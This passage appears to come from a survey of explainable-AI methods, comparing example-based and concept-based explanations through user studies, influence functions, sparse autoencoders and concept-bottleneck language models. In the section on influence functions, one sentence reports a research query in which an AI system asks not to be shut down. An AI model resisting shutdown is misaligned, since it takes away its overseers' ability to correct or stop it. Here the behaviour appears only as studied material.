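| Gull in a car park | 2.1 | 0.4 | +0.1, −4.6 |

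The gull over the sea looks ordinary because this classifier usually relies on water. For the woodpecker, the comparison shows a lack of wings but nothing odd about the water. Only the gull in the car park reveals the reliance on water, because the model used water *less* than usual there. Reading the prototype itself is a better check, since water has the highest relevance in it.

For this reason, Dreyer and colleagues recommend studying prototypes as well as outliers. In ImageNet's "carton" class, the most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark laid over the pictures. The outliers of the same class included a cluster of cats sitting in cartons, and the model used the cats as evidence for "carton". Other prototypes revealed wrong labels, such as tigers in the class "tiger cat" and buses in "passenger car". A blurred photograph from an unrelated dataset passed as a typical "Windsor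 tie" because the model had learned to associate blur with that class.

One test of PCX compared how well relevances and plain activations describe a class. Given images from eight related classes, such as species of cat, PCX matched 56% to 71% of them to the right class with relevances, depending on the network, and 28% to 40% with the highest activations. Part of the gap may arise because relevance is calculated for a particular class score and so carries information about that class. In a second test, on networks that identify birds, PCX recognised images from unrelated datasets better than three established methods did. On two other sets of networks, one of those methods was slightly better on average.

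PCX doesn't need a list of concepts in advance, but a person still has to look at reference images and decide that entry 212, say, means "water". Dreyer and colleagues call the choice of readable concepts an open question. They treat each single entry as a concept, which is convenient and allows exact reconstruction, but an entry can easily respond to several unrelated things.

### From descriptions to pictures

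*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) instead starts with an expert's verbal descriptions of the concepts that distinguish the classes. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, then turns each description into pictures. For five species of wild bee, an entomologist's advice led to three concepts: "fuzzy orange", "fuzzy yellow with black stripes" and "smooth shiny dark brown".

The classifier's feature extractor converts these pictures, and some random ones, into latent vectors. For a new photograph, CoProNN finds the ten nearest vectors and counts how many belong to each concept. In the bee study, a concept counted as present if at least four of the ten belonged to it. The reader gets a sentence of the form "this is species A because X is present and Y is absent", optionally with a generated picture of each concept.

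CoProNN divides ten votes among the concepts, with a threshold of four for a concept to count as present. It can therefore find at most two concepts at once, and a vote for one leaves fewer for the others. One of the bees, *Andrena bicolor*, is both fuzzy orange and shiny brown, but CoProNN confidently found only one of the two.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the scores with the concepts each class should have. CoProNN's scores matched these concepts better than TCAV's on all five animal classes from ImageNet, and better than those of both TCAV and a third method on four of the five bee classes. As with concept activation regions, this agreement doesn't show that the classifier uses the concepts, because the calculation leaves out the prediction head.

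A user study by Chiaburu and colleagues gave little evidence that explanations helped. People classified ten photographs of bees after seeing the model's suggestions, eight of which were right. The 41 people who saw only the suggestions got 8.05 right on average, about what they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. The 34 who also saw explanations got 8.24. This difference is only about half its standard error if the reported spreads are standard deviations, though the study calls it a trend. On average, people accepted 0.47 of the two wrong suggestions with explanations and 0.59 without. This difference is also well within what chance could produce, though the study claims that the explanations helped people spot wrong suggestions.

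For the seabirds, CoProNN has the full vocabulary problem, because the expert must think of "water" before the generator can make pictures of it. The generator may also put water behind a "bird with webbed feet" even if the description doesn't mention it, and the neighbours would then match because of the water.

Influence estimates could join the two kinds in the opposite direction, from a concept back to the training data. The formula for influence functions works for any quantity that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. One can therefore replace the loss on a query q with C, the contribution of "water" to its seabird score:

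change in C from removing example z ≈ (1/n) ∇C(q, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A negative value means that removing z would weaken the model's use of water. Adding up the values for all images of gulls over the sea would estimate how much they contributed to that use, which a list of neighbours can't do. The calculation assumes that the direction for "water" stays fixed when the model changes, and it has all the problems of influence estimates in deep networks. It also requires the concept to be identified first.

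### Teaching concepts that have no names

Examples should be most useful when nobody can put a concept into words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach such concepts to the four chess grandmasters mentioned earlier.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers took positions on which two versions of the program disagreed, so that the relevant knowledge was likely to have come late in training. For each one they compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with inferior ones it had considered, and looked for a vector v with as few active entries as possible such that

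v·(latent vector in the preferred line) ≥ v·(latent vector in the inferior line)

at every step. (They reversed the sign for plans that avoid something.) Such a vector stands for something that the preferred plan has more of, and other positions that satisfy the same inequalities serve as its examples.

Most of these vectors were useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another program, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. This student trained on some of the examples and was tested on the rest, and the researchers compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could rebuild its vector more accurately than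 patterns from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remainder. Passing the second filter suggests that a concept is rare in human play, though some people may still know it.

The grandmasters first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or told the players which puzzles shared one, and each player had a different set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

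| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four people improved. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which looks too small. Because scores change by whole puzzles, any 13 changes with this average and these rises and falls must have a standard error of at least about 0.32. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors instead of 7, and even that assumes the 13 concepts are independent, although they come from only four people. Some improvement is still more likely than none.

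The cause is much less certain. All four players studied the concepts, so there was no comparison group, and every puzzle in the last phase came from a concept they had studied. After seeing a dozen or more of AlphaZero's solutions, a player may simply have learned to look for strange, quiet moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. They also mention differences in puzzle difficulty and describe the study as a proof of concept. The experiment with student programs did have a control. For the human players, including a few last-phase puzzles from concepts they had *not* studied would have helped to show whether they had learned the concepts or only to look for unusual moves.

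In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first played it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. This seemingly pointless detour prepares a queen sacrifice later in AlphaZero's plan. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed and White stands better after the sacrifice, which would lose if the pawn were still on its starting square.

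A second puzzle for this concept also begins with a quiet move that prepares an unusual sacrifice, though on another part of the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, but they say this description may be incomplete and the common element may not be obvious. They related the concept's vector to those of concepts with human names, and found links to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmaster who studied the concept solved none of four puzzles before and two of four after, but we can't tell from this score whether he learned the same concept that AlphaZero uses.

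## Do people understand a model better from examples or from concepts?

All four grandmasters in the chess study learned from examples, and nobody gave them the concepts in words, so the study doesn't compare examples with concepts. A fair test would show examples to one group and concepts to another, and give both the same task. Two studies of image classifiers come close to this. In one, the groups did about equally well. In the other, people who saw a plain grid of images did far better than people who saw concepts. Neither study showed people the known cases most similar to the image in question.

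### Predicting the model's output

After their experiments on probe datasets, Ramaswamy and colleagues ran a study with 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person looked at photographs of places and guessed which of four classes a model had predicted. One group saw ten pictures that the model had assigned to each class. The other three groups saw each class described by a weighted list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts. People in these groups ticked the concepts they found in the photograph, and the interface added up the weights to give each class a score.

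In an illustration from the paper, a bed adds 4.2 to the score for "bedroom" and a sofa subtracts 1.3. Someone who ticks both gets 2.9 from these two concepts. Someone who overlooks the bed gets −1.3, and another class may then have the highest score.

| Explanation | People | Concepts recognised | Model's output predicted | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 25 | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
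| 16 concepts | 25 | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 50 | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| 10 example images | 25 | | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Guessing would give 25%. The gap of 4.8 percentage points between 8 concepts and examples is small compared with the standard deviations of 23.9 and 30.2 points. If these describe the spread between people, the gap has a standard error of about 7.7 points. The results are then compatible with concepts being anywhere from 10 points worse to 20 points better. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that concepts offer "little to no advantage", but the study was too small to show that the two kinds of explanation are equally good.

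The accuracy figures for concepts also measure how correctly people ticked the boxes rather than how well they understood the model. The researchers calculated each class's score from a person's ticks and counted the highest-scoring class as that person's prediction. The study used only photographs for which correct ticks lead to the model's output, so anyone who ticked every box correctly would have scored 100% without looking at the weights. Leaving out the other photographs favours concepts. People in the example group had to make the comparison themselves, but their accuracy was still within 5 percentage points of the concept group's, and they took less time.

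People in the example group could also do the task easily without understanding the model. Someone who recognises a kitchen can match it to other pictures of kitchens without knowing anything about how the model recognises them. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either kind helped. Using images that people can't identify unaided would make the test harder to pass without understanding the model. *Explaining Classifications to Non Experts* (2022) did this in a study of example-based explanations, in which 96 people judged a model's readings of familiar and Kannada numerals.

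The recognition figures are more informative. Even with a list of only eight concepts, people missed more than a quarter of those in the photograph. This is a problem for concept bottleneck models, because real users would make mistakes when correcting the concepts, unlike the simulated bird expert.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also asked people to choose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, and told them what share of the model's predictions each would explain correctly. Only 6% chose 64, and 82% chose 8, 16 or 32. The researchers recommend a limit of 32. The evidence for that exact number is weak, because there was no option between 32 and 64, and about 73% of people chose 16 or fewer. Recognition had also dropped by more than ten points between 8 and 16. But any limit in this range rules out showing people all 112 attributes of the bird model.

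### Finding planted biases

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could work out which attributes a model relies on. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. Peeky has one pair of legs moved inwards, and Stretchy has the same pair moved outwards. They planted two biases in the training data. When the leg position was ambiguous, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. When it was clear, Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and Stretchies mostly had round ones. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the class.

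Because the researchers controlled the pictures, they could change one attribute at a time and see what happened to the network's output. They then compared three displays of 50 images each:

- **Sorted grid:** random pictures in five columns, from those the network was very certain were Peekies to those it was very certain were Stretchies.
- **Concepts:** five parts found by a factorisation based on ICE, each illustrated by example pictures with the relevant regions highlighted.
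- **Counterfactuals:** rows of pictures in which one animal changes step by step until the network's output moves from one class to the other. The network was invertible, so the researchers could alter a latent representation and run the network backwards to get a picture.

Each of 240 people saw one display and marked five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network. The researchers excluded 48 of them, whose written answers showed little effort or a serious misunderstanding. The others gave the following shares of correct answers:

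| Attribute (correct answer) | Sorted grid | Concepts | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 45.8% | 100% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 32.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 32.2% | 90.3% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 18.6% | 79.0% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 32.2% | 71.0% |
| Average | 80.8% | 32.2% | 84.5% |

People did better with the grid than with the concepts on every attribute, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. With only two possible answers, an uninformative display should give about 50% correct, so the concepts actively misled people. In the concept group, 81% thought the background mattered and only 46% thought the legs did.

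Their comments help explain this. Many people expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, and one complained that every picture had at least the whole animal highlighted. As with the red ball, highlighting the animal can't show whether the model uses its colour, block shape or leg position. Sixt and colleagues chose overlapping attributes because they are common in real images. Faces, for example, show race and gender in the same pixels.

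The result is strong evidence against this display but weaker evidence against concepts in general. The five parts had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.34 with the network's output, so people could learn little from them, however well they read them. The parts also had no names, and example pictures illustrated each one. The study therefore compared, in effect, two ways of arranging examples, and only the grid arranged them by the network's output. The study didn't test a named concept such as "red", which would have avoided most of these problems.

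The correct answer for posture is also debatable, and someone who called it relevant was not clearly wrong. Bending the animal reversed 3.6% of the network's predictions, while changing the block shape reversed 3.9%. The median change in the output was slightly larger for bending, but bending pushed the output in either direction, whereas changing the shape tended to push it in a consistent one. This ambiguity can't account for the poor results with concepts, because most people who saw concepts also failed to recognise that the legs mattered, and changing the legs reversed 42% of predictions.

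Counterfactuals did about as well as the grid overall. Everyone who saw them noticed the legs, and more people found the colour bias than with the grid. But more people also thought the background mattered, because the altered pictures changed it very slightly. Twenty-one people noticed this change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

Some people also expected every picture to fit the rule. They reasoned that colour couldn't matter because both animals came in both colours, and most of them missed the colour bias. The same mistake could affect any explanation by examples. A reader who sees a blue ball among the neighbours of a red one might decide that the model ignores colour, when it only gives colour less weight than something else.

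### Sorted, typical and similar examples

The grid probably helped because it showed contrasting cases together. For the seabird classifier, a grid sorted by its output would have gulls over the sea at one end and landbirds in forests at the other. The gull in the car park would appear away from the other gulls, and a reader could start to suspect that the classifier relies on the water. Nearest neighbours lack this contrast, so the grid's success isn't evidence that methods such as SimplEx would help people find a bias.

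Ramaswamy and colleagues used typical pictures of each class as examples. These were the same whatever photograph the person was judging, so they didn't show which known cases the model treated as close to that photograph. The weights of the concepts came from a separate model that predicted the classifier's output from human labels, so the study also didn't test explanations that use the classifier's latent representations, such as TCAV.

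The two tasks also measure different abilities. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps helped people learn about some features a network was sensitive to, but gave very limited help in predicting its output for new images. A person may know that a network uses colour and still not know whether colour or leg position will decide its output for a particular picture. So even if sorted examples are best for finding biases, another kind of explanation could be better for predicting outputs.

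### What people prefer

Asking people which explanation they prefer is much easier than measuring what they learn from an explanation. *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020) is the largest study of these preferences. Participants on Mechanical Turk saw an input, a model's prediction and two explanations, and chose the one that explained the prediction better. After filtering, the study had 4,970 answers from 455 people.

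Later papers don't always describe the winner accurately. It was a method called ExMatchina, which shows the training examples whose activations in the last convolutional layer are most similar to those of the input. It therefore uses similar cases, and no concept-based method took part. The competitors all marked parts of the input. They included Anchor, which looks for a part that is enough to keep the prediction, and Grad-CAM++, a more precise version of GradCAM. The figures show how often people chose each method when it was one of the two options:

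| Method | Images | Text | Audio | Heartbeat traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest training examples | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | | |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | | |

People preferred examples by a wide margin for images, audio and heartbeats. For short messages labelled positive or negative, they preferred LIME, which highlights words. Jeyakumar and colleagues noticed that the messages nearest to the input often seemed unrelated to it, whereas the nearest images usually showed the same kind of object in a similar position.

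These preferences are weak evidence of whether people understood the models. The researchers give the example of an aeroplane in the sky. A heatmap might mark the sky because the model relies on it, but people would rather see the plane marked, so they may reject an explanation that reveals a real fault. The nearest examples would be other planes in the sky, which look sensible and hide the fault, as the gulls over the sea did.

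A NeurIPS reviewer of *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020) made a similar objection, writing that the question measures which explanations people agree with instead of how good they are. The reviewer suggested asking people to guess the model's prediction and including a control group without explanations. The objection is strongest for heartbeat traces, which most people can't read. Jeyakumar and colleagues had to supply the correct diagnosis in the attention checks for that part of the study.

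*Help Me Help the AI* (2022) includes concepts in the comparison. Its researchers interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a bird identification app, for about an hour each. They showed the users three of the app's identifications, two of them wrong, with four kinds of invented explanations: heatmaps, similar training photographs, weighted lists of concepts, and prototypes. The prototypes were boxes around parts of the bird, matched to parts of other photographs, as in ProtoPNet.

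Fourteen of the 20 people liked prototypes best. Most also liked concepts, because birders identify and describe birds by their parts, but they found terms such as "white body" too general, and four found the numbers or the format overwhelming. Everyone found similar photographs easy to understand, but eight thought they conveyed little.

Jeyakumar and colleagues' participants liked examples best, but they could only choose between examples and marked-up inputs. The Merlin users didn't think much of heatmaps either, so the two results may not conflict. The two groups also wanted different things. Fourteen Merlin users hoped to get better at identifying birds, and concepts and prototypes show which parts of a bird to look at. That is a good reason to like an explanation, but it doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true of the model. An explanation that listed beaks and wing bars would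 teach these users about birds even if the app relied on the water in the photo.

Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the Merlin study as evidence that people prefer concepts to other forms of explanation, such as heatmaps and examples. They leave out prototypes, which people in the study liked most. A prototype singles out one part of the bird, as a concept does, and shows it in another photograph, as an example does. But some prototypes were ambiguous, and seven people suggested combining them with another kind of explanation. The researchers propose boxes that users can tap to see the matching prototype with a short description, such as "white stripes across the folded wing".

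The explanations were mock-ups, so the interviews can't show whether anyone would understand the app better with real ones. Some users raised this problem themselves. One said that similar photographs would feel like "cheating interpretability" unless the app worked by grouping similar photographs. Two asked whether the model recognised the listed concepts first and then the bird, or whether a separate program had produced the list afterwards. The clinicians' opinions of SimplEx have the same limit.

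### Preference, trust and performance

In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues found in experiments that people's ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they made decisions with an AI's help. How well people could predict the AI's output from its explanations was not a reliable substitute for measuring those decisions either. The second finding makes the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues a weaker guide to practice, because its main task was predicting the output. That may still be the right task for someone who wants to understand the model and has no decision to make.

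*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021) measured how well people performed when shown similar cases. People saw an image, a model's label for it and one kind of explanation, then judged whether the label was right. Heatmaps helped them no more than the nearest training examples did. This result supports similar cases better than their popularity does, although it compares them only with heatmaps. Judging whether a label is right is also different from understanding why the model chose it.

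An explanation can even make people worse at judging a label. Two Merlin users worried that a convincing explanation would make people believe a wrong identification, and that beginners would then learn the wrong bird. *HIVE* (2022), the study whose interface Ramaswamy and colleagues adapted, found that explanations from several methods, including prototype networks, increased people's trust in predictions even when the predictions were wrong. This fits how prototypes work, since a network that mistakes one species for another will still find a similar-looking wing in a photograph of the wrong species.

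Concepts give a reader more to check in such cases. One Merlin user said they would doubt an identification if the explanation mentioned red feathers and the bird had none. But readers can catch only mistakes about concepts they can see and recognise, and participants in the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues often failed to recognise the concepts.

Knowing about a bias may not change what people do, either. In pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues asked people whether a model was fit for use, and people approved it even when they knew it was biased. The main study therefore asked about attributes instead, so it can't show whether the people who found the biases would have acted on them.

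### Choosing better examples

If examples differ so much in what they reveal, choosing them well could matter as much as choosing between examples and concepts. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) uses concepts to choose examples. The method first discovers concepts in the classifier's latent space. A user then labels some images, and the method estimates how much weight that user gives to each concept. Someone who can tell cubes from cylinders but confuses red with orange would get a high weight for shape and a low one for colour.

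The method simulates this user and looks for training images where the model's explanation would most reduce the simulated user's confidence in the model's label. The idea comes from research that found people learn most from correcting mistakes they were confident about. The user sees the chosen images with heatmaps and the model's labels, but not the concepts, which the method uses only internally.

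Rong and colleagues tested this with 100 people, on traffic signs and on birds. Half saw 20 examples chosen by I-CEE, and half saw 20 chosen by Bayesian Teaching, an earlier method that assumes all users reason alike. All participants then predicted the model's label for 15 new images. Accuracy on traffic signs was 11.5% higher with I-CEE, a statistically significant difference. On birds, the two groups did about equally well. The I-CEE group was more accurate on the six birds that the model misclassified (46.3% to 40.3%), but Rong and colleagues report no significance test for this difference.

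The study didn't test whether examples should differ from person to person. The researchers chose the examples for one simulated user, who could tell apart only two of four classes, and matched the participants to that user by first teaching them only two classes. On traffic signs, Bayesian Teaching's examples mostly showed what mattered for two of the classes, while the test covered all four. The gain may therefore come from using examples that cover every class, which doesn't require modelling anyone's expertise.

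To show what a unit inside a network responds to, researchers often generate a synthetic image that activates it as strongly as possible. Sixt and colleagues cite a study by Borowski and colleagues, which found that ordinary photographs that activate the unit could be more helpful. Discovered concepts also need pictures to give them meaning, and the study supports using real photographs for this. However, it tested how well people understood single units, which is a smaller task than understanding why a model made a prediction.

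## How do the two kinds of explanation work for text?

In the study of preferences by Jeyakumar and colleagues, text was the exception because people preferred highlighted words to similar training examples. Words are easier to read than pixels, but much of what matters in a text can't be found in any single word. Tone and topic are spread over whole passages, and a negation reverses the meaning of the words around it. A language model may also receive only fragments of words.

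Suppose a film review consists of the words "not bad at all", and an imaginary model scores it from −3 (very negative) to 3 (very positive). An analyst deletes parts of the review and runs the model again:

| Words left in | Model's score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| "not", "at all" or "not at all" | 0 |
| "bad" or "bad at all" | −3 |
| "not bad" | 1 |
| "not bad at all" | 2 |

SHAP averages how much each part adds to the score. It gives "not" +2.33, "at all" +0.33 and "bad" −0.67, which add up to 2. A reader would conclude that "bad" counts against the film, yet deleting it lowers the model's score from 2 to 0. "Not" looks like strong praise, although it would presumably lower the score in "not good". The calculation is correct, but it splits a meaning that only the whole phrase has into separate scores for its three parts.

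The concept "mild praise" treats the phrase as a unit and groups the review with one that says "decent enough", though the two phrases share no words. A similar example could show the same connection if the model represents the two phrases alike. But the nearest example might say "not good at all", which has almost the same words and the opposite meaning.

None of this shows that the model uses "mild praise". Testing that requires changing the praise, leaving the rest of the text alone, and checking whether the model's output changes.

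### Editing restaurant reviews

For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked crowdworkers to make such changes to 2,299 restaurant reviews, altering one aspect of each (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keeping everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". With the edits, the dataset has 15,089 texts. Five people labelled every aspect of each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the text from one to five stars. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

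The effect of a concept on a model is then a subtraction: the model's output for the edited review minus its output for the original. The researchers trained BERT, a widely used language model, to predict the star rating, and compared the average effect of making an aspect positive instead of negative on people's ratings and on BERT's:

| Aspect | Change in people's rating | Change in BERT's rating |
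|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two well aligned, and the order of the aspects is the same. But BERT reacted to service about 45% more strongly than diners did, though part of this gap may come from averaging over different sets of reviews. An explanation that gave service an effect of 0.98 would be correct for diners but would understate the effect on BERT.

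They then tested whether explanation methods could predict how an edit would change the model's output for an individual review. The methods included TCAV and INLP, which erases a concept by repeatedly removing the directions that linear probes use to detect it. The baseline was to find another original review whose aspect labels matched those of the edited one. For example, to predict how adding a friendly waiter to the lobster review would change the model's output, the baseline might find "Great pasta, lovely room, charming staff" and subtract the output for the lobster review from the output for the pasta review.

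The baseline was best at capturing both the direction and the size of the effects. INLP tied with it on direction alone, and S-Learner, which uses logistic regression to predict the model's output from the aspect labels, matched the best result on one of the measures. Hardly any method for measuring concepts could beat a well-chosen example, but the researchers could choose the example well only because they already knew which concepts to match. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary nearest neighbours would do as well.

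The comparison was somewhat unfair to TCAV. The baseline and S-Learner received information about which change to predict, as well as estimated labels for all four aspects, while TCAV received neither. TCAV also measures how fast an output changes for a tiny step, so it shouldn't be expected to give the size of a complete change from rude to friendly. But INLP had no more information than TCAV and still matched the baseline on direction, so missing information can't fully explain TCAV's poor performance.

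### Letting a language model do the editing

Having people rewrite thousands of texts is slow, and they can only edit the aspects someone chose in advance. UnCLE, the framework in *Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026), uses a language model instead. It first extracts concepts from a text, then has the language model write new versions in which each concept is present or absent, and runs the model under study on them. Existing methods such as LIME and SHAP then estimate how much each concept, rather than each word, affects the model's output.

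Take the review "The plot is thin, but the acting is not bad at all", and suppose a classifier gives these probabilities of a positive review:

| | Praise for the acting | No praise for the acting |
|---|---|---|
| **Complaint about the plot** | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **No complaint about the plot** | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Praising the acting adds 0.4 in both rows, and complaining about the plot subtracts 0.3 in both columns. No score has to be divided between the words "not" and "bad".

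Rules also apply to more texts when they use whole concepts instead of particular words. An Anchors rule usually lists words whose presence is enough to keep a model's prediction the same. For BERT on film reviews, such rules applied to 3.9% of the altered texts, while rules that used concepts from UnCLE applied to 24.5%.

Liu and colleagues also measured how often an explanation correctly predicted whether a model would keep its original answer for an altered text. They compared UnCLE with TBM and LACOAT, two concept-based methods for text:

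| Model and texts | LACOAT | TBM | UnCLE with SHAP | UnCLE, all explanation types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, film reviews | 65.8% | 78.3% | 87.1% | 90.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3, fake news | 66.7% | 75.4% | 82.3% | 87.3% |
| BERT, film reviews | 73.4% | 82.4% | 86.3% | 92.6% |
| BERT, fake news | 75.2% | 81.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% |

UnCLE is clearly ahead, but the comparison favors it because the altered texts came from changing concepts, which is how UnCLE builds its explanations. In the first two rows, the model under study, DeepSeek-V3, also rewrote the texts.

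The rewriting is the larger uncertainty. On four sets of texts, between 94.7% and 98.1% of DeepSeek's versions contained the requested concepts and lacked the forbidden ones. That is reassuring, but the check doesn't detect other changes. A language model asked to remove the complaint about the plot may also make the review shorter or more enthusiastic, and the classifier may react to those changes. CEBaB's human raters also labelled the other three aspects, so an unwanted change in one of them would at least show up. Liu and colleagues found that explanations from UnCLE helped 18 graduate students predict a model's answers, but only for images.

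### Concepts inside a language model

Changing the text treats the model as a black box, but researchers can also use sparse autoencoders to look inside it for directions that many texts share. This has become the most popular way to search language models for concepts that nobody has listed in advance. Researchers have found directions for the Golden Gate Bridge and emotional states, for example. Memorable examples don't show that the method finds the right directions, so researchers have compared it with simpler methods.

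*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on the entries of sparse autoencoders and on ordinary latent representations. The autoencoders had no consistent advantage, even when data was scarce or labels were wrong, where they might have helped. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Google's Gemma models. One of the simplest methods, which subtracts the average representation of texts without a concept from that of texts with it, was best at detecting concepts. Asking a model in the prompt to write about a concept worked better than any intervention on its activations.

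These comparisons favour the simpler methods in one respect, because those methods start with labelled examples of the concept. A sparse autoencoder has to find the concept without labels, and people mainly want one when they have none. More worryingly, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that random versions of sparse autoencoders matched fully trained ones at detecting concepts from a few entries and at changing outputs. If so, success in these two tests is poor evidence that training has found the model's own concepts. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, a company that builds concepts into its models, so they are not neutral about sparse autoencoders.

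*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) also builds concepts into the model. Its text classifiers, called CB-LLMs, must predict through a layer of concepts that ChatGPT proposed. The paper reports accuracy competitive with ordinary classifiers. As with image bottlenecks, this accuracy is weak evidence that the concept scores mean what their names suggest. The concept labels came from another model, which scored each text by how closely its representation matched the concept's. Such a model might well place "not bad at all" too close to "bad".

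Madsen and colleagues object that these concept lists are too narrow for a general language model. A list made for sorting news into a few categories won't cover programs, proofs or recipes.

### Which training texts mattered?

An influential text can be easier to make sense of than an influential photograph, because the reader can see what it claims. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov compared influential training examples with word scores on two tasks: classifying sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They found influence functions particularly useful on the second task, where the answer depends on how two sentences relate and a highlighted word often has no clear interpretation. The influential examples also helped to reveal accidental patterns in the training data,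 such as a tendency for the answer to be "yes" when the sentences share many words.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* applied the same idea to models with up to 52 billion parameters. One query was an answer in which an AI system asks not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages tended to share short phrases with the answer, such as "continue existing", but were otherwise irrelevant. For the largest model, they were about related themes, such as the wish to survive. The influential passages for other queries also became more abstract as model size increased. Surprisingly, though, reversing the order of the key phrases in a passage reduced its estimated influence to almost nothing.

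Neither study could check its estimates for large models by retraining without each passage. The estimates are of each passage's causal effect, but they have the same weaknesses as all influence estimates in deep networks.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, is much simpler. It takes an answer from one of the institute's OLMo models, whose training data are public, and within seconds finds passages in those data that match parts of the answer word for word. The search doesn't rely on approximation, and the matches help users check whether a model has copied a sentence or where a claim might have come from.

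But a match shows only that a training document resembles the model's output. If a model writes "not bad at all", OLMoTrace may find the phrase in thousands of documents, and removing any one of them from the training data would almost certainly not change what the model writes. OLMoTrace also wouldn't find a passage that taught the model the same idea in other words. In the influence study, the passages that seemed to matter for the largest model were often of this kind.

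### A model that claims to trace everything

Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes its eight-billion-parameter language model as able to trace any token it generates to its context, to concepts people understand and to its training data. The later paper by Madsen and colleagues explicitly makes no claim about training influence, and its section on the training data is headed "Similarity not causation". The model turns its output into a vector and retrieves the training texts with the most similar vectors. These texts are nearest neighbours, like those the image methods find, and they don't show where an answer came from.

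The link to concepts is stronger, because the concepts take part in the calculation. Steerling-8B has a concept layer just before its output, and the score for each possible token y is an exact sum:

score of y = contributions of all the concepts + residual

Suppose the token "goal" has a score of 5, of which "football" contributes 3, "business planning" 1 and the residual 1. Removing "football" would lower the score by 3. As with MCD's remainder, a large residual would leave most of the score unexplained, so the developers penalise it in training. They also acknowledge that leakage can occur, giving the example of a concept called "sports" that might carry hidden information about gender even though its contribution would still be numerically correct.

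Steerling-8B measures the effect of a token in the context by replacing it with a special mask and recording how the score changes. The model was trained to generate text by filling in masked tokens, so it has already seen the mask. This makes the mask a better substitute for a missing input than most, and choosing a substitute was also a problem for LIME's image segments.

The developers generated the concepts automatically. A language model attached short tags to 44 million pieces of text, about 14 million of them distinct tags. The developers sorted these into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent ones, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. That left about 33,600 concepts describing content, to which they added 126 labels for tone, references to demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment. Another model then labelled the training data with them.

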